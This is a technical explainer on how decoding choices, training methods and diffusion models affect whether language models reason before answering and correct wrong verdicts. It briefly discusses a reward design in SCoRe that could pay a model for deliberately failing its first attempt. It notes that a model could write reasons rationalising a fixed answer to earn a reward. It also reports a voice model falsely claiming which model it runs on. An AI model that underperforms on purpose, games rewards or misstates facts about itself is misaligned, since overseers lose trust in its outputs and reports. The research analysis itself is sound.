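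Prompts change the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, and decoding is the method for choosing tokens from those probabilities. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the most probable response may not start with the most probable first word.

Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.4. The most probable explanation after "No" has a probability of 0.1, and the most probable one after "Yes" has a probability of 0.3.

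- "No" with its best explanation: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- "Yes" with its best explanation: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

Greedy decoding picks "No" and so misses the best "Yes" response, which is twice as likely. Beam search with a beam width of two keeps both "No" and "Yes" after the first step, so it can find the response with probability 0.12.

Sampling would still produce "No" 60 percent of the time, spread over many explanations, so the model doesn't really favour "Yes". "Yes" comes out ahead only because more of its probability falls on a single explanation. That concentration could be a sign that an answer is true when the true answer has one obvious explanation and a false one needs an invented excuse, because invented excuses can vary. The model could, for example, invent many different factors for 9677.

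But these probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, and a false explanation can be as likely as a true one. If the best explanation for "No" also had a probability of 0.3, the false response would have the higher probability, 0.18 to 0.12. Many people believe they remember a seahorse emoji, so a model may assign a high probability to a false explanation that follows "Yes".

Beam search can also drop the right verdict before the explanation begins. Suppose the openings "No,", "No.", "Yes," and "Yes." have probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2. A search that keeps two responses would keep only the two that begin with "No". Either problem could help explain why beam search didn't remove snowballing in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

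### Branching at the first token

Instead of "No" or "Yes", a response could begin with "Let" or "The current year", which leaves the verdict open. Chain-of-thought decoding, the method in Wang and Zhou's *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), uses this by taking the k most probable first tokens and continuing each one greedily. Some of the resulting responses answer at once, while others work through the problem first.

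To choose between them, the method measures how confident the model is when it writes the final answer. For each of the n tokens in the answer, it takes the probability of the most likely token, p₁, minus that of the second most likely, p₂, and averages the differences:

Δ = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂)

Responses that include reasoning before the answer tend to have a higher Δ. According to *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025), the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 Large on GSM8K from 34.8 to 63.2 percent without prompting it to reason. Current chat models usually write out the steps of such problems anyway, so they have less to gain. The method also requires generating k responses to deliver one, and a model can be confident of a wrong answer.

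*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) tries to choose better branches. The most probable first tokens often lead to nearly identical wrong reasoning, so the method picks tokens further down the ranking, with gaps between ranks that grow like the Fibonacci numbers. It also goes back to the first point in each response where the model's confidence dips and tries a different continuation. This could catch a mistake made partway through the reasoning, which branching only at the first token would miss.

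### Voting

Majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency, is simpler. The model answers the same question several times with sampling, reasoning before each answer, and the most common answer wins. If each of five independent attempts is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6, this is about 68 percent. For p = 0.4, it is about 32 percent, because voting between two possible answers makes the result wrong more often when each attempt is usually wrong. With 25 attempts, the figures become about 85 and 15 percent.

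The formula applies to one question at a time. A model that gets 60 percent of a test right may always answer the same 60 percent of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, in which case voting would change nothing. The snowballing experiment was close to this case, since sampling at a high temperature left nearly as many wrong answers as greedy decoding.

Taking a majority vote over several sampled answers helps little if the model answers before it reasons. If "No" has a probability of 0.6, a large enough vote will almost always pick "No", which greedy decoding would have picked in a single attempt. If the model reasons first, its attempts can reach the right answer by different routes, although the model's misconceptions still affect all of them.

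Sampling settings can hide a minority answer completely. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on decoding for reasoning models, lists the recommended settings for Qwen3's reasoning, including a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least that value. If "No" starts at 90 percent and "Yes" at 10, the temperature raises "No" to 97.5 percent. Since "No" alone now exceeds the 95 percent threshold, "Yes" will never appear, however many times the user repeats the question.

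Wu and Yao compared voting with repeated verification on MATH-500. Adding votes improved accuracy steadily but only slightly. When tokens were limited, repeatedly verifying the latest answer did better than voting.

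## What can training change?

Training changes a model's weights, which prompts and decoding leave unchanged. Developers can use it to try to make a model reason more before it answers, or retract a wrong answer afterwards. Training only on correct solutions gives a model no practice at retracting wrong ones, so teaching it to retract requires different data.

### Examples that reason first

The most direct way to make a model reason first is to train it on responses that do. In supervised training, developers adjust the weights to make example responses more probable. If each example has a question x and a verdict v but no reasons, training minimises

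−log p(v | x)

With reasons r before the verdict, it minimises

−log p(r | x) − log p(v | x, r)

The model then practises drawing its verdict from written reasons.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, compared two ways of training GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. It got 16.5 percent of the GSM8K word problems right when trained on answers alone and 42.9 percent when trained to write its steps first.

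Written steps hardly helped on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles the researchers devised, where they raised accuracy from 76.7 to 77.5 percent. The model has to find a chain of statements, such as "every lempus is a rorpus", that links one invented category to another. An early wrong step stays in the text, just as an early verdict does. In one example, the model reached a dead end and made up the statement "Every yumpus is a rempus" to get out of it, much as GPT-4 made up flights.

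Training can also improve answers that come first. In a method called iCoT, developers train a model on full written solutions, then remove tokens from the beginning, a few at a time, until only the answer is left. The resulting model answers at once and got 30.0 percent on GSM8K, nearly double the score of the model that never saw the steps. Both models have the same number of layers, so some of an answer-first model's errors come from how it was trained.

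### Pause tokens

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tried delaying the model's answer without asking it to reason. They added 10 or 50 copies of a special pause token after the question and ignored the model's output until the last pause token. Like Greenblatt's filler numbers, these tokens let the network do more computation in parallel but add no layers. Unlike the filler numbers, they are also used in training.

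The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, inserting pauses at random to make up a tenth of each sequence. They did not score the model on predicting the pauses, since learning to do so would be pointless. They then trained it further on nine separate tasks, again with pauses. The resulting model beat an ordinary one on eight of them. The largest gain was 18 points, on finding answers to questions in a given passage. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5 to 8.5 percent, which fits the limit on dependent steps.

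These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers reported the better of the results with 10 and 50 pauses for each task. The larger gains also depended on including pauses from the start of training. Adding them to an ordinary model only in later training produced smaller gains, on about five tasks, and lowered GSM8K accuracy. Hao and colleagues found that adding pauses to GPT-2 at that stage made no difference on GSM8K.

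### Reasoning without words

When a model writes a reasoning step, it reduces its whole internal state to one token and starts the next pass from that. Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues, skips the token. It feeds the state at the top of the network after one pass directly into the next, in place of the representation of a chosen word. Hao and colleagues call this state a continuous thought. After a fixed number of these, the model goes back to writing tokens.

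Unlike a pause, each continuous thought carries a finished result from the top layer back to the bottom one, so six thoughts allow six more passes in sequence. A thought can also keep several options open. After the first thought in one ProsQA puzzle, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After the second, it gave 0.87 to a category it could reach only through a different first step. A model that had written "lempus" would have had to continue from there.

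The model can't easily learn this from questions and answers alone. Hao and colleagues began with written solutions and replaced the steps with thoughts in stages, starting from the first step. Without these stages, accuracy on GSM8K was 14.4 percent, lower than with no reasoning. They also ran the same stages with pause tokens instead of thoughts, and with the steps removed and nothing added.

| How GPT-2 trained | GSM8K | ProsQA |
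|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Stages, with continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Stages, with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Stages, with nothing added | 21.6% | 95.5% |

The paper presents its ProsQA results as evidence that continuous thoughts let a model search several paths at once. But the model did almost as well on ProsQA with nothing in place of the written steps, so most of the gain must have come from the staged training. Continuous thoughts made a clear difference on GSM8K. Written steps still did better there, but continuous thoughts used only about 8 tokens per problem, compared with 25 for written steps.

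A later method, CODI, trains a model to match the internal states of a teacher that writes out its steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined both methods, but its largest model was Qwen3-4B, so these results are weak evidence about the models people use every day. Models of any size would still have the disadvantage that nobody can read a continuous thought as text. Hao and colleagues could partly decode the first continuous thought on maths problems, where it often corresponded to an intermediate number in the calculation.

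### Rewards for right answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to questions with known answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This method doesn't need example solutions. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, made it widely known.

The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this network is expensive and unstable to train when the reward arrives only at the end of a response. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without it. As *CAPO* (2025), a paper on medical reasoning, explains, GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each response with the rest of the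 group. In the common form, response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where r stands for the rewards in the group and sd for their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times. In four responses it answers immediately, and one is right. In the other four it reasons first, and three are right. Half the responses are correct, so each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to −2 for the answer-first responses and +2 for the reasoning-first ones, so training pushes the model towards reasoning first, although the reasoning itself earned no reward. If all eight responses had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing.

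To keep a single group from changing the model too much, GRPO limits how far each token can move. If ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good response earns nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the effect, although it used a different algorithm. Rewarding right answers raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition maths problems from 52.6 to 61.8 percent. The prompt already told the model to reason before answering, so the gain came from better reasoning rather than from moving the reasoning ahead of the answer.

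### How corrections can teach mistakes

Ordinary text contains few corrections, which may be one reason for the self-correction blind spot. Developers could add some, but a corrected mistake has two parts, the error e and the correction c, and ordinary training makes both more probable:

log p(e | x) + log p(c | x, e)

The first term trains the model to make the error, while the second teaches the intended lesson. A model trained on many replies that begin "No" and then change to "yes" might learn to open with "No" so that it can correct itself afterwards.

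One remedy is masking, which drops the first term. The error stays in the text the model reads, but training doesn't reward the model for producing it.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether this is necessary. They used computer-generated maths problems in which each quantity depends on others. A common mistake is for the model to begin a sentence about a quantity before it has worked out the others that quantity depends on.

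When the model named a quantity it wasn't ready to compute, a probe of its internal state could detect the mistake immediately afterward in about 60 percent of cases. The researchers used detectors of this kind to send the model back to the end of the previous sentence, where it randomly sampled a new continuation. Although the detectors were 99 percent accurate, this raised accuracy on the hardest problems in one set only from 78 to 80 percent.

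Training on corrections worked much better. Ye and colleagues inserted wrong quantities into the solutions, each followed by a marker that means "go back". When every sentence had a 50 percent chance of starting with such an error, accuracy on those problems rose from 78 to about 94 percent. The amount of training text was the same, so this model was trained on fewer problems than the one that used perfect solutions.

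Masking was mostly unnecessary. Even without it, the model went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average with errors at a fifth of the steps. The errors were random, which helps explain this. If a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and half the examples contain an error there, each correct continuation has a probability of 25 percent and each wrong one about 6 percent, so greedy decoding will pick a correct one.

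Yes/no questions lack this protection because they have only one wrong verdict. If half the examples opened with it, the right and wrong openings would be equally likely. Real mistakes also tend to repeat, unlike random ones. So masking would probably matter more for verdicts than it did in these experiments.

Ye and colleagues also found that a model trained only on perfect solutions couldn't learn the skill through light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of added parameters. Retraining all the weights worked, but took about as much training as including the corrections from the start. Tsui, however, reduced an ordinary model's blind spot with additional training. That model's earlier training data presumably included at least some corrections from the web, while the data for Ye and colleagues' model had none.

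Good corrections are hard to collect, but simple imitations may be enough. One method copied a later step of the solution to an earlier place and marked it as a mistake. Training on these imitations worked nearly as well as training on real errors, perhaps because it taught the model not to skip ahead.

### A backspace key

A correction still leaves the wrong word in the text. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) gave a model a backspace token that deletes the token before it. They taught the model to use it by occasionally inserting a random token and then a backspace into a training text. Where the random token appears, the model's target is still the correct next token, so the model never learns to produce the random one.

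The training also uses text the model has written, and penalises the model for drifting from the kind of text in the data. This part seems to matter more than the backspace. When Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on web text, the full method scored 0.91 on a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, compared with 0.85 for ordinary training and 0.84 for ordinary training with backspace examples.

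The full method also did better than ordinary training on arithmetic in different number bases. In four examples, the researchers put wrong digits at the start of the answer. The model deleted them every time, but the answer it then wrote wasn't always right. Asked for 4354 + 33 in base 8, it deleted a wrong 5 and wrote 4417 instead of 4407. The paper reports three correct results out of four, but only two of the printed answers are correct.

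After a backspace, the model has no record of what it deleted. The text is exactly what it was before, and so are the probabilities for the next token. Under greedy decoding, a model that deletes a wrong "No" will write "No" again. With sampling, it can escape. Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.6 and "Yes", the right answer, 0.4, and the model deletes "No" nine times out of ten but never deletes "Yes". The chance that "No" is still there in the end is

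0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4) ≈ 13 percent

This assumes that the model can recognise a wrong verdict once it has written it, and a stray digit is much easier to recognise as a mistake than an unsupported "No".

### Starting again

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to discard a whole response and start again when they have begun to write something harmful. The model produces a reset marker, and the software removes everything up to the marker from the output. The discarded text stays in the model's context, so it can inform the new response.

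The training has two stages. In the first, the model reads the start of an unsafe response and learns to continue with a reset and a safe reply. The unsafe start is masked. After this stage the Llama 3 8B model reset in only 0.2 percent of its responses to harmful requests.

The second stage, called direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of responses, making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In one kind of pair, both responses start with the same unsafe text, but the better one resets and continues safely while the worse one carries on. The probability of the shared start cancels out of the comparison, so this training doesn't teach the model to start unsafely. A second kind of pair discourages needless resets. Its better response is safe, and its worse one starts safely, resets and then becomes unsafe.

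After this stage, 1.5 percent of Llama's responses were unsafe, compared with 5.3 percent for an ordinary supervised version (6.1 percent in the paper's abstract). For Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 10.6 to 6.1 percent. But Llama now reset in 49.9 percent of its responses to these requests, including some that had begun safely. On average, users waited about a second longer for the first word that wasn't discarded. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

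*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that a full reset is wasteful when a long response contains a single bad sentence, and instead lets the model go back to any point. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs how far back to go. A full reset would be less wasteful when the opening verdict is wrong, because there is no earlier text to keep.

None of these three methods was designed for wrong verdicts, which are harder to catch. Harmful text is usually recognisable as it appears, but a wrong "No" may look fine until the explanation shows that it's wrong. By then, a chat interface would usually have shown the answer to the user and would have to remove it.

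### Rewarding a second attempt

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, leaves the first answer in place and trains the model to improve on it. Whether or not the first answer is right, the model is then told that it might contain an error and asked to correct any there is. The correction isn't a retraction in Yang and Jia's sense, because the model doesn't reconsider until asked.

Before training, the request made Gemini 1.5 Flash less accurate. The model corrected wrong answers on 4.6 percent of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8 percent.

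| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Successful corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Rewards for a single attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

In the second row, the model was trained only to imitate corrections. Every example changed a wrong first answer, so the model learned to change answers whether or not they were wrong. Adding examples in which a right answer stays the same fixed that problem, but then the model seldom changed anything. As training went on in a similar experiment, which paired wrong answers with right ones, the model got better at correcting the fixed set of errors it trained on but worse at correcting the errors it made itself.

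Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch, because the model always practises on its current mistakes. But it can earn just as much reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and in practice it soon stopped changing its answers. SCoRe therefore has a first stage that rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts move away from those of the original model. This keeps a supply of realistic errors to practise on. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

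r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1, which could reward a model for failing its first attempt on purpose. With α = 2, two right answers earn a reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0 percent with and without the bonus, and the bonus raised second-attempt accuracy from 62.6 to 64.4 percent. The second stage also penalises departures from the original model, which may have helped, and failing on purpose increases the reward only if the model can reliably correct itself afterwards.

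Before training, the model lost 11.2 points of accuracy on its second attempt. After SCoRe training it gained 4.4, which gives the paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points. The SCoRe model's final answers were 2.6 points more accurate than those of a model trained only to get the first attempt right. It corrected about one in seven of its wrong first answers and changed few right ones to wrong ones. On a programming test, where SCoRe was used with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the second attempt helped more, raising accuracy from 52.4 to 64.6 percent.

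### When the reasoning and the answer part ways

A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on the reasoning before it. If a model reasons its way to B but then gives the correct answer, A, training makes the whole response more probable, including the faulty reasoning and the switch to a different answer. This should be a particular problem for yes/no questions, where a guess is right about half the time.

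*GRPO-CARE* (2025) measured the mismatch between reasoning and answers in models that answer questions about images and video. After ordinary GRPO training, agreement scored 57.9. The researchers then added a bonus for correct responses whose answers followed well from their reasoning. A slowly updated copy of the model estimated how probable each answer was given the reasoning, and the bonus depended on how a response compared with others in its group.

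Agreement between reasoning and answer rose to 82.4, and accuracy rose from 46.7 to 53.4 percent on the hardest of three levels. Another version had the copy write its own answer from the reasoning and gave a reward if the two answers matched. That also greatly improved agreement, but it made training unstable and lowered overall performance.

The mismatch also appears in models built specifically to give verdicts. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trains a model to reason about an action on a computer screen and then judge whether it is right. During GRPO training, its researchers noticed that the judgment could contradict the reasoning, so they discouraged such "yes but no" answers by adding a reward of 1 when the two match.

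*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) describes training that rewards a different kind of agreement, between answers to logically equivalent questions. If a model answers that a cup is to the left of a plate, it should also answer that the plate is to the right of the cup. According to the paper, a model can be consistently wrong, so the training adds this reward to the usual one for accuracy.

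Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer also doesn't ensure that the reasoning produces the answer. A model whose answer is fixed early could earn the reward by writing reasons that match it.

### Choosing when to reason

A model trained to reason doesn't always reason before it answers. Reasoning takes time and money, so developers offer faster settings or let the system decide when to use it. In Huang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 almost never reasoned at low effort. If the system wrongly treats a question as easy, the user gets an answer-first response even though the product could have reasoned first.

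Speed matters especially in spoken conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the voice model that ChatGPT has used since July, which listens and speaks at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool. It can pass questions that need a web search or deeper reasoning to a stronger model, initially GPT-5.5. Users can choose Instant for fast responses, or Medium or High for more time spent on reasoning.

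The day after the launch, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reported that the new model had answered two when Husk asked how many e's are in "seventeen". In the September video, it spelled the word correctly but insisted on three. At one point it said "Alright" and fell silent, but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it said, "No, it's still three." Landymore reported that it also claimed to be running on GPT-6, although GPT-Live-1 had answered without delegating.

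The stronger model could only have helped if GPT-Live-1 had delegated the question to it. Counting letters in one word looks easy, so a system that delegates questions that seem hard may well answer this one itself. Training the stronger model to reason better doesn't solve this, because a faster, weaker model first has to delegate the question.

Husk asked why the user's objections hadn't prompted the voice model to get its answer checked, and an OpenAI employee called this a good point. An objection would be an easy signal to use for deciding when to delegate. Delegating would also be safer than having the fast model reconsider by itself, since models often give up right answers under pressure. But the user would already have heard the wrong answer, and would have to know enough to object.

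GPT-Live could delegate sooner without leaving the user in silence, because it can keep talking while the other model works. It would have to avoid giving its own verdict meanwhile.

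## Would a model that does not write from left to right avoid the problem?

A model that can write later parts of a response before earlier ones can put its verdict at the top without writing it first. Some language models already work this way, but because they have no fixed writing order, they can still write the verdict first.

### A first step that depends on the last

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that writing order is only part of the difficulty, because training a model to predict one token at a time can keep it from learning to plan. In their test, several paths lead away from one central node, and the model has to write out the path that reaches a given goal. A small example has two paths:

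A → B → C → D → E

A → F → G → H → I

The prompt lists the eight links in random order and gives A as the start and E as the goal. The correct response is A, B, C, D, E. (The real test uses random numbers, so the names give nothing away.)

Only B is hard. To choose between B and F, the model has to determine where each path ends. It could do this by working backwards, because only one link leads to each node: E comes from D, D from C, and C from B.

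In ordinary training, though, the model is given the correct text up to the token it has to predict. By the time it predicts C, the text already contains B, so it can copy C from the link that starts at B. It can copy D and E in the same way. Only B trains the model to trace a path, and a nearly correct trace predicts B no better than a random guess.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They also tried two other kinds of training. In one, they replaced the correct answer in the input with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node at once from the prompt. In the other, the model predicted one token at a time but wrote the path backwards from the goal.

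| Graph (path length includes the start) | One token at a time | All tokens at once | One at a time, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than picking a path at random. When the researchers gave it a random first step, it almost always followed that path to the end on graphs with up to ten paths, whether or not the path led to the goal.

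Predicting all the tokens at once removed the shortcut, and the model learned the last nodes first and worked back to B. But the model failed completely on the largest graphs, where it could not learn the training examples. A smaller transformer solved only the easiest graph, and Mamba, a different type of network, solved none. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examines the test, also notes that the method did not work consistently.

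Writing backwards worked on every graph, so predicting one token at a time works when each token follows easily from the ones before it. Putting the reasons before a verdict helps in the same way, because the verdict then follows more easily from what is already written.

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test large modern models in this experiment, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Left-to-right models can learn to plan ahead to some extent, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with rhymes.

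### Filling in the blanks

A diffusion language model gives up left-to-right writing altogether. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters that many later experiments use. To train it, they hid a random share t of the tokens in a text behind a mask and had the network predict the hidden ones from the rest. Training minimises

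−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens), for all masked positions i

The share t varies from almost none of the text to all of it, so the network learns both to fill in a single missing word and to write a whole text from nothing. It can use the tokens on both sides of a gap.

To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts with a response made up entirely of masked positions. At each step it predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. In its usual setting, it keeps the ones with the highest probability. A response of eight tokens, written in four steps, might develop like this when a user asks in 2026 whether 2027 is next year:

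1. □ □ 2026 □ □ □ □ .
2. □ □ 2026 plus one □ □ .
3. □ □ 2026 plus one is 2027 .
4. Yes since 2026 plus one is 2027 .

The reader sees an answer-first response, but the model wrote "Yes" after it had written most of the explanation. The verdict therefore had the probability p(v | x, r), as in a reasoning-first response, without the need for a hidden draft.

However, nothing guarantees that the model will settle on its reasoning before its answer. If "No" is among the most probable tokens at the first step, the model keeps it and writes an explanation to fit it. LLaDA's basic procedure, which Nie and colleagues call "low-confidence remasking", masks only predictions from the current step, so a token that the model has kept never changes.

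### Answer first, in both kinds of model

*Thinking Out of Order* tested whether diffusion helps when the answer has to come first on the page. It hid numbers in passages of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7", and asked for the result of a formula. The models wrote their reasoning either above or below the answer.

| Model and order of writing | Reasoning first | Answer first |
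|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA, most probable tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| LLaDA, forced to write left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

Qwen lost 62 points when it had to answer first, while LLaDA lost 12 in its usual setting, where it can write in any order. When LLaDA had to write from left to right, it still got 47.2 percent right, even though, like Qwen, it then had no written reasoning to draw on. The order of writing therefore accounts for only about 10 points of LLaDA's 28-point lead over Qwen, and other differences between the models must explain the rest.

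Qwen was also far more accurate than LLaDA when it could reason first. A developer who wanted the answer at the top would have done better to let Qwen reason first and then have a program move the answer above the reasoning.

LLaDA tended to fill in hard answers later. It filled in the answer to X + Y + Z after about 10 of 256 steps, and the answer to (X − Y × Z) × W after about 203. But it got only one of the 109 hardest problems right, so delaying the answer wasn't enough. With X + Y − Z, it filled in the answer after about 13 steps, and accuracy levelled off at around 55 percent. The researchers suggest that the model didn't fill in this answer later because it seemed about as easy as finding the three numbers.

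Training matters too. Dream, a diffusion model retrained from a left-to-right Qwen model, lost about 46 percent of its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems when it answered before reasoning. Qwen lost about 67 percent, and LLaDA lost only a few percent.

### Reasoning on top, answer already fixed

Free ordering can also do harm by letting a model fix its answer before the reasoning that appears above it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, recorded the step at which LLaDA fixed each token while solving MATH-500 problems. The responses placed the reasoning above the answer, but with room for 512 tokens, LLaDA fixed the answer before at least half of the reasoning in 73.9 percent of them. It typically fixed the answer 23 percent of the way through generation.

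To prevent this, the researchers let the model fill in only positions close to the leftmost gap, which made it write roughly from left to right. Accuracy rose from 27.5 to 35.6 percent. With room for 1,024 tokens, the same restriction added only 0.4 points, because LLaDA rarely wrote much reasoning after the answer at that length. Having less room for the response seems to encourage early answers, at least on these problems.

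Asking for reasoning could make the problem worse. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share of responses in which the answer came early from 15.9 to 24.5 percent and lowered accuracy from 76.9 to 74.3 percent. The restriction raised accuracy to 82.5 percent without the added sentence and 83.2 percent with it. Without the added sentence, the restriction corrected 59.5 percent of the errors in which the answer had come early and 16.4 percent of the other errors.

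Hard problems might cause both early answers and mistakes, so Yeom and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They turned GSM8K questions into multiple-choice ones with one position reserved for the answer, and kept the model from filling it in until halfway through. For comparison, they delayed one reasoning token that the model would have filled in at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
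|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer clearly helped more, so at least some of the errors came from answering too early. Without the delay, both models filled in the reserved position almost at once, even Dream, which had usually answered late on MATH-500. A JSON record with a fixed answer field might also make a diffusion model answer early. If so, putting the reasoning field first would protect a diffusion model less than it protects a left-to-right one.

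### When the early answer is right

Early answers are often correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, checked what answer LLaDA would have given at each step, even while the answer's position was still masked. On GSM8K, the right answer had appeared by the halfway point in 97.2 percent of cases when the model filled in positions at random, and in 24.2 percent when it used its usual order. Adding "Answer:" at the end of the response raised the latter figure to 75.8 percent, which fits the finding that marking a place for the answer makes it appear earlier.

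The 97.2 percent is less impressive than it looks. Halfway through generating a response in random order, half the tokens are visible across the response, possibly including the last line of the calculation, and the model may simply be copying the result from there. Li and colleagues also counted only responses that ended with the right answer, so their figures don't show how often an early answer is wrong.

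They used the finding to make the model faster with a method called Prophet, which tracks the gap in score between the top two candidates for the answer and fills in everything else in a single step once the gap is large enough. This cut the number of steps by up to a factor of 3.4 with little loss of accuracy. Prophet deliberately makes the model commit to an answer early, which is reasonable for easy questions but risky if a wrong answer scores well above the others.

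### Putting off the hard words

A model that fills in the most probable tokens first leaves the uncertain ones for later. That helps if the verdict is uncertain, but Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, found that the words LLaDA puts off are often "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since", which determine where an argument goes next. By the time the model returns to them, it has written what follows and only has to find a word that connects the two parts.

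Ni and colleagues compared free order with left-to-right order using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. With one attempt, free order was competitive and often better. With more attempts, left-to-right order did better because its attempts varied more. After 1,024 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a programming test, LLaDA had solved 21.3 percent of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6 percent only in free order.

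A user who asks once would therefore notice little difference. The loss matters more for reinforcement learning, which can reward a good solution only if the model produces one. Ni and colleagues had LLaDA write from left to right during this training and reached 89.1 percent on GSM8K. The trained model could still fill in several tokens at once.

*LogicDiff* (2026) replies that the trap appears mainly when the prompt contains no worked examples. When there are examples, the model fills in its reasoning in a sensible order without help, and imposing an order is unnecessary and occasionally harmful. Ni and colleagues also limit their criticism to general reasoning such as maths and programming. They cite earlier work in which models that could write in any order did better on Sudoku and on zebra puzzles, where a solver combines clues to work out who owns what. In a Sudoku, the easiest square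 to fill in next could be anywhere on the grid.

For yes/no questions, free ordering should help most when the model is nearly undecided, because the model will then put off the verdict. It should help least when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong verdict, as it did for most of the wrong verdicts in the snowballing experiment.

### Going back to a filled position

A diffusion model could correct such a verdict if it could mask the verdict's tokens again. Methods that do this are called remasking. Li and colleagues describe one called WINO, which fills in many tokens quickly, checks them using an extra block of positions, and masks the doubtful ones again. The check needs this block, or something like it, because LLaDA's training covers only masked positions, so the network is not trained to judge tokens that are already visible. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov,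 2026) includes built-in error correction among the techniques for building a practical system.

Remasking the verdict leaves the explanation in place, so the model can use it to choose a new verdict, whereas a backspace in a left-to-right model would erase the explanation too. Suppose the model first chose "No" with a probability of 0.6 and then wrote a sound explanation that raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.9. Masking the verdict again would correct it.

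But the model may have written the explanation to fit the "No". If the explanation is that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, masking only the first word will probably produce the same "No" again. The model would also have to mask the false factors, and to do that it has to detect that they are false.

### What current diffusion models offer

LLaDA was an early attempt. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a stronger model of the same size and reports that the original still trailed Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the design up to 100 billion parameters.

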